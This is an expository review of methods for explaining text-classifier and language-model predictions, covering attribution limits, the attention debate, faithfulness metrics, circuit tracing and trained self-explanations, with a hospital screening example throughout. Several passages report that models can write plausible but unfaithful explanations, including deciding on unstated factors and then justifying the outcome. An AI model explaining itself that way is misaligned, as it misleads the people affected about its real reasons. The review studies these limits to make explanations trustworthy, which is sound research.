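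A bank's model uses only income, and gives an approval probability of 0.2 at the baseline income of zero and 0.6 at the applicant's £30,000. Completeness requires the score for income to be the difference, 0.4. The score is the same whether the probability is still rising at £30,000 or peaked at £25,000 and is now falling, so the applicant can't tell from a positive score whether earning more would raise the probability of approval.

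The proof generalises this. Pick any behaviour near the applicant and any score, and some model has both, because one can adjust its output far from the applicant until the score comes out as required. So anyone who uses only the score to decide between two possible behaviours faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Someone who ignores the model and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which is the best the limit allows.

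The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any such local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, but linear models aren't, and all these methods give the right answer for them. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the family, so it leaves open whether the methods do better on the networks that training produces.

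Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

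None of the datasets was text, and the proof assumes continuous features. The researchers say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. So the theorem doesn't directly apply to Shapley values computed by deleting words. It comes closer to applying to integrated gradients, which treats words as lists of continuous numbers. Still, "not bad" shows the same kind of failure on a small scale, because the Shapley value of "bad" is zero but deleting "bad" halves the probability.

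Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. A hospital could use far fewer runs for the nurse by entering her application again with the two-year gap filled in. This is the counterfactual method, so it has the same difficulty of choosing which changes to try.

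*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features tend to occur together and equally good models rely on them differently, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Lean, a proof-checking language, has verified the four-line proof. Suppose age and years of experience rise together among a hospital's applicants. One network may rely on age and another, trained the same way from a different random start, on experience, so a faithful ranking must differ between them. If the hospital retrains its model every month, the main reason for the nurse's rejection could change even though her application and the model's accuracy stay the same. This is a problem for anyone who audits these rankings, but it isn't a reason to avoid explaining the particular model that rejected her.

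### The dispute over attention

These methods all analyze a network from outside, or at least need someone to choose a baseline or a weighting. Attention seemed to avoid this because the network computes its own weights for the words while making the prediction.

In the networks in this dispute, each word's list of numbers h also reflects the words around it. A small component gives each position t a score s, and the network converts the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

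αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sₖ).

The model then forms the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ and predicts the label from that average alone. For natural language inference, the scores for the premise depend on the hypothesis, so "stick" might get a large weight when the hypothesis contains "empty-handed". Researchers displayed these weights by colouring the words and often took the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

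Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions on movie reviews, news, hospital records, question answering and SNLI. They compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were between 0.36 and 0.44 on SNLI, and between 0.05 and 0.14 on posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the part of the network that mixes neighbouring words with one that treats each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.53 and 0.59 on SNLI and about 0.65 on the sports posts. The low correlations are therefore probably due to the mixing, because the attention weight on a word's position applies to a list of numbers that may also describe the rest of the sentence.

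They then changed only the attention weights, keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative movie review, the largest weight was on "waste", which looks like a good reason for the prediction. But another set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they often found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determine the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

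Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the second experiment. A network's attention weights can't vary freely, because the component that computes them was trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for every text, so they hadn't shown that any one network would produce them. The average movie review in the data also has 179 words, so a great many different weightings can produce the same single output number.

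So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete rival networks. The training rewarded a rival for matching the original's predictions and for having different attention weights, with a setting λ for the balance:

loss = (difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention).

Such rivals exist. On movie reviews, one had clearly different attention from the original, and its predictions differed by 0.014 on average. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. But making a rival's attention very different usually moved its predictions further from the original's than Jain and Wallace's experiment had implied.

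They also tested whether the original weights contained useful information by giving them to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. They compared the results with those from equal weights and a rival model's weights.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes (F1) | Movie reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
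| From a rival network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly pick out words that matter for the task. But on a dataset about types of anaemia, the rival's weights worked just as well. On the two news datasets, fixing the full network's attention weights at equal values lowered F1 by less than one point, so attention could explain hardly anything there.

Neither side settled whether attention is faithful. The results from the simple network are only indirect evidence, because a word can be useful for the task even if the network being explained did not rely on it. Networks that give the same answers with different attention are also weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because they may reach those answers for different reasons, which each network's attention could accurately reflect. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether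 one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone looking to it for the one true explanation should be cautious.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used the same method to train rival networks on question answering and natural language inference, but failed to produce networks with different attention. Attention may matter more when a network has to compare two texts, or the method may just not suit those tasks.

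Current language models have many attention components in every layer, which makes their attention weights even harder to interpret. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a particular word. The forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the model's attention when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal. They show where the model moved information from, but not what the information was or what the model did with it.

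### Testing a highlight by deleting it

If several methods give different highlights, one would like to measure which is best. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with human highlights, including e-SNLI, and proposed two scores for faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

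comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, since the model should become less confident without the words that drove its prediction. It has low sufficiency, since the highlighted words alone should give nearly the same probability. The second name is confusing because a lower score means a more sufficient highlight. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

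Comprehensiveness works well when the effects of words add up, but poorly when one word reverses another, as in "not bad". Highlighting "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.7, and highlighting "bad" gives 0.4. Highlighting both gives only 0.3, because the model's output returns to 0.5 without them. The complete highlight therefore gets the worst comprehensiveness score, although its sufficiency is a perfect 0.

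On e-SNLI, the researchers compared three methods with random scores, all for the same network:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention was barely better than random on the first measure and worse on the second. On movie reviews, attention matched the human highlights best of the three methods but had the lowest comprehensiveness, so it was the most plausible and, by that measure, the least faithful. LIME did well on most of the datasets, perhaps partly because it computes its scores by deleting words, as the test does.

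Deletion also creates texts that nobody would write. Without "stick", the first premise reads "An adult dressed in black holds a", which is unlike anything the network saw in training. If the probability of contradiction falls, the stick may have been the reason, or the network may be reacting unpredictably to a broken sentence. The 0.5 for an empty review has the same problem, and every Shapley value depends on it. In 2018, Shi Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from texts and found that networks often stayed confident in their original answers when only a word or two of nonsense remained. By ERASER's measure, those leftovers would be highly sufficient highlights.

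Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this called Remove and Retrain, which retrains the network on texts with the words already missing, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. But retraining produces a different network. A network retrained on the hypotheses alone, like the one Poliak and colleagues built, can succeed by learning to use telltale words that the original network may not have used.

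A more drastic solution is to build the highlight into the model. In a design by Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola, one component selects some words and a second predicts the label from those words alone, so nobody has to guess which words the second component used. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on e-SNLI, a model of this kind reached an F1 of 0.917 when trained with human highlights and 0.903 without them, compared with 0.960 for the network that used the full text. Without human highlights, its selections also overlapped much less with the words people had marked (0.379 against 0.692). The design still doesn't explain why the first component selected those words or how the second used them.

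### What a highlight leaves out

Even if all these problems were solved and a hospital could get a perfectly faithful highlight for every decision, the hospital would still be missing some of the reasons.

A method that marks words in the input can't show that the reason for a prediction was something missing. If a model rejects a nurse because she spent two years out of work, the method can only mark the end date of one job and the start date of the next, because there is no phrase for the gap in her CV. She might well think the model had misread the dates. The e-SNLI annotators had the same difficulty with neutral pairs, such as one about a woman and child at a swing, where the rules let them mark words only in the hypothesis.

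Highlights also leave out knowledge that the text doesn't state. High scores for "stick" and "empty-handed" are equally compatible with a network that connects holding things with having full hands and one that has merely learned that these words occur together in contradictions. The two networks might treat "An adult wears a hat" differently, but their highlights for the stick pair could be identical.

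Finally, a list of scores for individual words doesn't show how the words work together. Shapley values split the joint effect of "not" and "bad" between the two words, and nobody can recover that effect from the scores. Some methods score pairs of words, but a 44-word sentence has 946 pairs, which is too many for a person to read.

### Tracing a prediction through the network

Attribution methods relate the input words to the predicted label. A newer approach tries to trace the steps of the computation between them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

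Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate part of the first. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, describes this replacement model. The model reproduces the layers that process information at each word, but uses 30 million features in place of the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For each prompt, the researchers add back any difference between the original layers' output and the imitation's as an "error node" that nobody can interpret.

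For a given prompt, a program then calculates how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as arrows. The program removes the parts that contribute little. Researchers read the remaining graph, name the features by looking at other texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

The model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that led more directly from Dallas to Austin.

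The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the original model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it output "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than deleting a word provides, because the prompt stays intact and the researchers predict what the change should do.

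The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt, so no highlight could have included it. For the stick pair, a graph might show a feature for full hands linking "holds a stick" to the label. Or it might show a direct path from "empty-handed" to contradiction and no role for the stick, in which case the sentence about hands would be a false explanation.

However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own impression, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they say, they found only a small part of what the model was doing. When they studied rhyming poems, they found features for a rhyme word planned in advance in about half the poems. They don't know whether the model wrote the rest without planning or the replacement model missed the plan. The method also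 takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so the graphs can't show why the model moved information from one word to another. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers published an extension of the method that covers attention.

The method also takes a lot of human time. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports a few hours of effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, and suggests that longer texts will need better methods and perhaps help from AI. Programs already build and prune the graphs, and Anthropic has released software that does this for openly available models. People spend the hours naming features, grouping them and deciding what the arrows mean. Language models can do some of this work. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons in 2023, and today's models are far more capable, so the 2025 figure probably overstates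 the time a graph would take now, though it is unclear by how much.

If a language model reads the graph, its account can be fluent and wrong, like any other explanation. A program can test that account by suppressing the features it mentions and checking whether the output changes as it should. But a CV is much longer than the prompt about Dallas, and even if an expert needed only one hour per rejection, explaining 1,000 rejections at a hospital would take more than half a working year. Somebody would also have to turn the nurse's diagram of features into sentences she could use.

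## Training a model to write an explanation with its answer

Another way to get sentences the nurse could use is to train the model to write them. Each training example contains an input, the gold label and a human-written explanation, and the model learns to produce the last two. Nobody has to choose a baseline, delete words or name features, and the explanation can include what a highlight leaves out. But the model learns to write what an annotator would have written to explain the gold label, not to explain anything the model itself did.

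### Three designs

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* sorts these systems into three designs by how the answer and the explanation depend on each other. Here, x is the input, a is the answer and e is the explanation.

A predict-then-explain system chooses its answer and then writes an explanation of it:

P(a, e | x) = P(a | x) × P(e | x, a).

An explain-then-predict system writes the explanation first and uses it to choose the answer:

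P(a, e | x) = P(e | x) × P(a | x, e).

A joint system differs in learning both tasks with the same network weights. If it writes the answer and explanation as a single string of text, it still produces one word at a time, so it follows one of the two orders above.

Both equations are the product rule of probability, which holds for any system. Suppose a system labels the stick pair a contradiction with probability 0.8, gives the explanation about hands in half of those cases, and never gives it otherwise. The label and explanation occur together with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the other order, the explanation has probability 0.4 and the label is certain given the explanation, so the product is again 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

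The designs differ in whether the system computes the label or the explanation first. If someone tampers with the explanation, for example by replacing the sentence about hands with one about shoes, an explain-then-predict system may change its label, while a predict-then-explain system will not because it computed the label before the explanation.

In predict-then-explain, therefore, the written explanation cannot influence the answer. The explanation could still describe the real reasons accurately, but the design doesn't ensure this. Explain-then-predict offers a useful guarantee only in a strict version, where the network that produces the answer never receives x and the last factor becomes P(a | e). All of that network's information about the input then comes from the explanation. If the network also receives x, it can produce the answer without using the explanation.

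*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) argues that even the strict version guarantees less than it seems to. The first network must already have worked out the correct label to write an explanation of it, and nobody can see how it did so. Human explanations of different labels also tend to have different forms. Many explanations of neutral pairs follow the pattern "just because X doesn't mean Y", and many for contradictions say that someone can't do two things at once. The second network can get the label from the form and ignore the content, in which case the explanation only encodes a label that the first network had already picked.

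Their own system writes three explanations for each pair of sentences, one supporting each label, and a second network uses these and the sentences to pick a label. To test whether the explanations' content mattered, they replaced each one with a random explanation for the same label from a different pair. Accuracy fell only from about 92% to between 88% and 90%. They then trained the second network to score an explanation lower if it belonged to another pair. After that, the same replacement cut accuracy from 91% to between 32% and 35%, about the same as guessing.

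### The e-SNLI models

Camburu and colleagues built systems of both orders in 2018. Their predict-then-explain system is the one described earlier, in which a writing component starts from the classifier's label and the list of numbers f. During training, it receives the gold label instead. Training minimises

loss = α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × (explanation loss).

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label or to the annotator's words. The explanation loss adds up over all the words, so it is far larger than the label loss. On test pairs, the trained model typically gave the annotator's next word a probability of about 1 in 10.6, which is a loss of 2.4 per word and 28 for a twelve-word explanation. A correct label with a probability of 0.84 has a loss of only 0.17. The weight α lets the researchers give the label more influence. They tried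 values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on a separate set of pairs.

The model labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so adding explanations had essentially no effect on accuracy. But the explanations were poor. The researchers read those for the first 100 pairs, giving partial credit where an explanation covered only some of the necessary points. The model had labelled 80 of these pairs correctly, and only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

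The explanation could be sensible even when the label was wrong. In one example, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The gold label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral. Its explanation was that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean posing for a picture, which is true but leaves out that the men are facing the camera. Camburu and colleagues took this omission as the reason for the wrong label. They may be right, but the component that writes the explanation would have had to justify "neutral" whatever the classifier's reason was.

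The explain-then-predict system consists of one network trained to write an explanation without being given the label and another trained to choose the label from the explanation alone. The second network was right 96.83% of the time when it read human explanations, so the explanations in this dataset nearly always reveal the label. In general, an explanation need not reveal the label. "A woman is a person" would explain both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

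| Model | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | none written |
| Predict then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining first produced much better explanations but lowered accuracy by about two points. However, the models differed in more than the order of the steps. About half the improvement in explanations came from attention, which let the writing component look back at individual words in the sentences. The researchers also trained and selected the explain-first networks only for their explanations, but selected the predict-first model only for its labels. The effect of order alone therefore can't be determined from these results.

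Camburu and colleagues concluded that a correct label from the explain-first system is more likely to be correct for the right reasons. Their hypothesis-only test partly supports this, because telltale words led to far fewer correct explanations than correct labels. But the test does not rule out Kumar and Talukdar's objection, because a network might still use those words to choose the form of its explanation. Given only "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", it could write that nobody can walk away and be empty-handed at the same time. The researchers would score this explanation as wrong, but a second network trained on e-SNLI would probably recognise the pattern and answer "contradiction", the gold label.

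The 2018 models also explained poorly on text unlike the photo captions they were trained on. On MultiNLI, which covers many kinds of written and spoken English, the predict-first model got 57% of labels right, but only 1.92% of its explanations for those correct labels were correct. Most were off topic or nonsense. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) found in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* that an e-SNLI model could produce explanations that contradicted each other.

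Much of the trouble was that the writing component had been trained only on the e-SNLI explanations. Two years later, Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the explain-first system from language models pre-trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and label accuracy rose to 86.22%. Where the label was right, their annotators judged about 92% of the explanations correct. Because the design was the same, this improvement in plausibility doesn't show whether the second network was using the content of the explanations.

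### Explaining first to get better answers

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, wanted explanations mainly to make a model more accurate. They paid annotators to explain the correct answers in CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and called the collected explanations CoS-E. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Many of the other explanations were of low quality.

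Their system has two stages. In the first, they trained GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, on 7,610 questions. GPT received each question and its choices, followed by the words "commonsense says", and learned to continue with the annotator's explanation. In the second, GPT wrote a new explanation for every question, and BERT, another pre-trained network, used the question and the explanation to score each choice. Because BERT also uses the question, this isn't the strict version of explain-then-predict.

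BERT alone answered 63.8% of the validation questions correctly. Adding human explanations during training, but not afterwards, raised this to 65.5%. Using GPT's explanations in both training and validation raised it to 72.6%. On the official test questions, the full system reached 64.7%, ten points above the best earlier model but far below the 95.3% that people score.

Rajani and colleagues also gave BERT the human explanations of the validation questions to measure how much a perfect explanation-writer might help. Accuracy rose to 89.8%, and it was still 84.5% when they removed the question and left only the explanation and choices. They call this comparison unfair because the annotators knew the correct answer. The answer appears in 58% of the human explanations, so an explanation can raise accuracy by giving away the answer without supplying any reasoning.

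BERT used the explanations, but not reliably. When the researchers replaced 50 of them with misleading ones, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. Yet on a harder version of CommonsenseQA with five choices, the system scored 55.7%, slightly below the 56.7% BERT scored alone. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens. The drawer was the correct answer, but BERT chose another. A reader could tell from the mismatch that something had gone wrong. If BERT had picked the drawer, the reader couldn't have told from the output whether the explanation had influenced the choice.

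They also tried the opposite order, giving GPT the answer followed by "because". This had little effect on what GPT wrote, even though an explanation can affect the answer only if it comes first. The explanations were often identical to those it wrote without the answer, or differed by a few words. People who saw only the explanation and the choices guessed the system's answer 42% of the time for both orders. With human explanations, they guessed the annotator's answer 52% of the time.

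### One string of text

*WT5?!*, by Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), made the joint design very simple. Narang and colleagues started from T5, a pre-trained Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. To classify a film review, T5 receives the word "sentiment:" followed by the review, and writes "negative" or "positive". They put "explain" in front of the input and changed the target output to text such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". When the input did not include "explain", the model learned to write only the label.

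Because the label is just the first part of the text, the model needs no separate writing component and no special weighting of two losses. One model can also learn from examples with and without explanations. Narang and colleagues used this to train on far fewer explanations and to explain examples from other datasets. The model still follows the predict-then-explain order, even though a single network produces both the label and the explanation.

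They tested it on two datasets with free-text explanations, e-SNLI and CoS-E, and two with highlights, Movie Reviews and MultiRC. In MultiRC, the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. For the highlight datasets, the model had to copy the relevant parts of the input. The larger of their two models had 11 billion weights. For each dataset, they showed 100 of its explanations to crowdworkers and asked whether each one supported the label. Five people judged each explanation, and the majority decided. They did the same with the gold explanations.

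| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Best earlier accuracy | Model's explanations rated correct | Human explanations rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3% | 91.6% | 90% | 78% |
| CoS-E | 82.7% | 83.7% | 30% | 16% |
| Movie Reviews | 99.0% | 92.2% | 94% | 99% |
| MultiRC | 86.6 (F1) | 87.6 (F1) | 50% | 51% |

The e-SNLI result is much better than the 2018 one. The researchers say the model classifies and explains at or above human level on these datasets. Model size mattered most where the task needed outside knowledge. A version with 220 million weights came close to the larger model on e-SNLI, with 90.9% accuracy, but reached only 59.4% on CoS-E.

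### Why a higher score need not mean a better explanation

The model also scored higher than people on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. On e-SNLI it scored 33.7, while one annotator's explanations scored 22.5 against those of two others. On CoS-E it scored 5.17, about ten times the 0.51 that Narang and colleagues got for explanations they wrote themselves. The model probably scored high because it learned the quirks of the dataset, including its mistakes, and Narang and colleagues don't think it explained better than they did. A clear explanation that an expert writes in their own words scores low on BLEU.

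The crowdworkers' ratings avoid this problem because they don't compare the explanation with a reference. But with only 100 explanations in each group, chance could account for several points of the 12-point lead on e-SNLI. The human explanations are also easy to beat. A person paid to write hundreds of them will sometimes be careless or leave out a step, whereas a model trained on half a million can learn what a typical acceptable one looks like. On CoS-E, crowdworkers accepted only 16% of the human explanations, so doing better there is not much of an achievement.

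The bigger difficulty is the rating question. Raters judge whether the explanation supports the label, which measures plausibility. In one of the model's e-SNLI examples, the premise describes a person getting ready to bowl and the hypothesis describes a person napping on a couch. The model answered contradiction and explained that nobody can do both at once. A rater would accept that explanation, but the model may have relied only on the word "napping", because mentions of sleep often signal contradiction in SNLI.

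Narang and colleagues warn that their own method is only a "surface-level improvement" in interpretability, and that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

### What each design costs in accuracy

Once T5 was available, researchers could compare the designs on the same underlying network. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained the 220-million-parameter version in three ways. One model gave only labels, and another wrote the label and then the explanation. The third was a strict explain-then-predict system with two copies of T5, in which the second copy received the explanation but not the original sentences or question.

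| Dataset | Labels only | Joint | Strict explain-then-predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 90.81% | 89.11% |
| CoS-E, three choices | 69.16% | 64.84% | 53.47% |
| CoS-E, five choices | 61.75% | 55.61% | 45.45% |

The differences are small on e-SNLI, but the strict system, the only one that forces the answer to depend on the explanation, loses about 16 points on CoS-E.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from hiding the question. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a reasonable explanation for someone who knows the question, but a network given only this sentence and the answer choices has to guess the question. Even with human explanations, a network without the question got 84.84% on the three-choice version, compared with 90.42% for one given the question. On e-SNLI the gap was only about one point, probably because Camburu and colleagues told their annotators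 to write explanations that make sense on their own.

The strict system's first network also wrote worse explanations than the joint model. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave both systems' explanations to the same answer-choosing network. On three-choice CoS-E, that network chose the correct answer from 62% of the joint model's explanations but only 53% of the strict system's. The strict system's first network was never trained on the answers, so it could learn which answer to support only from the human explanations.

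It is less clear that a joint model has to lose accuracy. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, also used T5 to compare four designs, and none differed statistically significantly in accuracy from the labels-only model. The largest drop was 2.1 points on CoS-E, or about 20 of the 950 validation questions. They found no significant gain even when they used human explanations purely to improve accuracy, so they didn't reproduce the benefit that Rajani and colleagues had seen with GPT and BERT. Perhaps much of that benefit had come from adding a second pre-trained model with knowledge that BERT lacked, which would matter less for a stronger network.

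Hase and colleagues estimate that the explanation alone reveals the answer about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% on CoS-E. A model trained on these explanations may learn to pick up the answer and neglect the rest, which they suggest is one reason models learn so little from human explanations.

### Learning to trust explanations that are always right

A network that learns from human explanations can also come to depend on them too much. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to write explanations and BERT to choose labels from both the input and the explanation. They tested this on e-SNLI and on ECQA, a later set of explanations for CommonsenseQA that also covers why the wrong choices are wrong.

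| Explanations in training | Explanations in testing | ECQA accuracy | e-SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8% | 89.8% |
| Human | Human | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Human | Generated | 25.3% | 84.4% |
| Human, then generated | Generated | 46.0% | 86.6% |

On ECQA, the accuracy of a network trained with human explanations fell from 94.5% to 25.3% when it was given GPT-2's explanations instead. That is close to the 20% expected from random guessing, and lower than the accuracy of a network given no explanations. People who knew the answer had written the human explanations, so relying on them always helped during training. GPT-2 generated its explanations without being given the answer, and they often supported a wrong one.

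Further training on generated explanations brought accuracy back up to 46%. BERT had apparently learned, to some extent, to distinguish useful explanations from useless ones. On e-SNLI, accuracy dropped less because the sentences are usually enough to find the label, but generated explanations never improved it.

The results of Kunz and colleagues mostly agree with those of Rajani and colleagues, who report that their 72.6% came from using generated explanations in both training and testing. That setup corresponds to the last row of the table, where generated explanations also beat having none on ECQA. Kunz and colleagues thought the results conflicted, because they describe Rajani and colleagues as having trained BERT on human explanations and tested it on generated ones. To explain the difference, they suggest that the poor quality of CoS-E might have taught BERT to be cautious.

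They also compared explanations from two versions of GPT-2, one trained only to write explanations and one trained to predict labels as well. Three of the researchers rated 200 examples from each dataset. On ECQA, they judged that 28.5% of the first version's explanations gave valid reasoning, compared with 10.7% of the second's. BERT scored about the same with either version's explanations, 46.0% with the first and 46.8% with the second.

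One question is about how an archaeologist felt when he saw artefacts he knew were fake, and the proposed answer, "painful memories", is wrong. The explanation-only version generated "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is sensible. The other version generated "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person", which is nonsense, but the researchers suggest that the word "embarrassed" might have helped BERT choose a better answer. If so, the explanation influenced the prediction, but not through the argument a human reader would see in it. A reader can therefore misunderstand how a system uses its explanation, even when it does use it.

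GPT-2 and BERT are small models, and Kunz and colleagues accept that larger ones might behave differently. They still strongly advise against treating a generated explanation as evidence of how a model made its prediction.

### Explanations on request

Today's general-purpose models explain their answers without training on e-SNLI or CoS-E. A user can ask for an explanation before or after the answer and specify its length and style. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model. The model had to say which of two statements goes against common sense, "Pollutants cause pollution" or "Trees cause a lot of pollution". It chose the second and explained that trees absorb carbon dioxide and other pollutants. The explanation is fluent and correct, and it uses knowledge that neither statement contains.

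Asking a model for a reason after its answer is called predict-then-explain. Chain-of-thought, where the model reasons first, is a form of explain-then-predict, but not the strict form, because the model can still see the whole input when it writes the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs* tested both orders on a range of models and found that reasoning first did not give more faithful explanations, although many people expect it to. The tasks may have been easy enough for the models to answer without reasoning in advance, and the result might be different for harder problems that a model can't solve without writing out intermediate steps.

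*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) asked models to select the evidence for an answer and to explain the answer, and varied which they did first. Of all the passages chosen under at least one order, an average of 87% were chosen under both. Similarly, Rajani and colleagues found in 2019 that GPT wrote much the same explanation whether or not it already had the answer.

Matton, Ness and colleagues report in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) that current models' explanations can still be plausible but unfaithful. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help an observer predict how the models will behave on related inputs.

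Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, returned to training models on example explanations, but made the examples with an attribution method instead of collecting them from people. The method picked out a word that seemed to influence the model's prediction, and they trained the model to name that word. The explanations became more faithful on all three tasks they tried, and the improvement partly carried over to longer explanations and to tasks not used in training. This addresses the main weakness of e-SNLI and CoS-E as training data, which is that annotators explain the gold label and know nothing about the model. But the new examples can only be as accurate as the attribution method, and different attribution methods often disagree.

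The early experiments still apply to a hospital that uses a general-purpose model to screen applications. If the hospital asks for a reason after the model has rejected the nurse, the text of that reason can't have affected the decision. If it asks for the reason first, the model still has her whole application as input when it decides, and may rely on something it didn't mention. The hospital could prevent this by giving only the written reasons to a second model and letting that model decide. But this might reduce accuracy, as it did for Wiegreffe and colleagues on CoS-E, and the first model could still determine the outcome based on unstated factors and write an explanation that leads to it. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, but the other problems would remain, because they come from the order in which the system produces its text and the input each model receives.

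## Collecting explanations from people

The self-rationalising models of 2018 to 2020 learned to write explanations by training on ones written by people. Researchers also use human explanations to guide models as they learn a task, and as a standard for judging how plausible a model's own explanations are. A model may therefore learn to imitate a careless human explanation, and may later receive a lower score for writing a better one.

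### Decisions before anyone writes

People produced the explanations in more than 90% of the 65 datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed. A few collections reuse existing text, such as the closing paragraphs of fact-checking articles. The writers are mostly crowdworkers, though some are students, experts or the researchers themselves. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, point out that crowdsourcing gives access to many annotators but little control over quality, and they expect experts to write more useful explanations. Almost anyone can explain the stick pair, but explaining why a nurse's licence doesn't qualify her for a post requires knowledge of the licensing rules.

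Researchers must also decide whether the person who explains a label should be the one who chose it. Most dataset builders give annotators a gold label and ask them to justify it. This guarantees an explanation of the "right" answer, but the annotator may not believe that answer is correct. Someone who thinks the adult might put the stick down before leaving would label that pair neutral, but would have to explain why it is a contradiction. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an annotator who doubts the label can offer a hypothesis at best and a guess at worst. They would rather collect the label and the explanation from the same person or, if that isn't possible, ask the annotator whether the label seems right.

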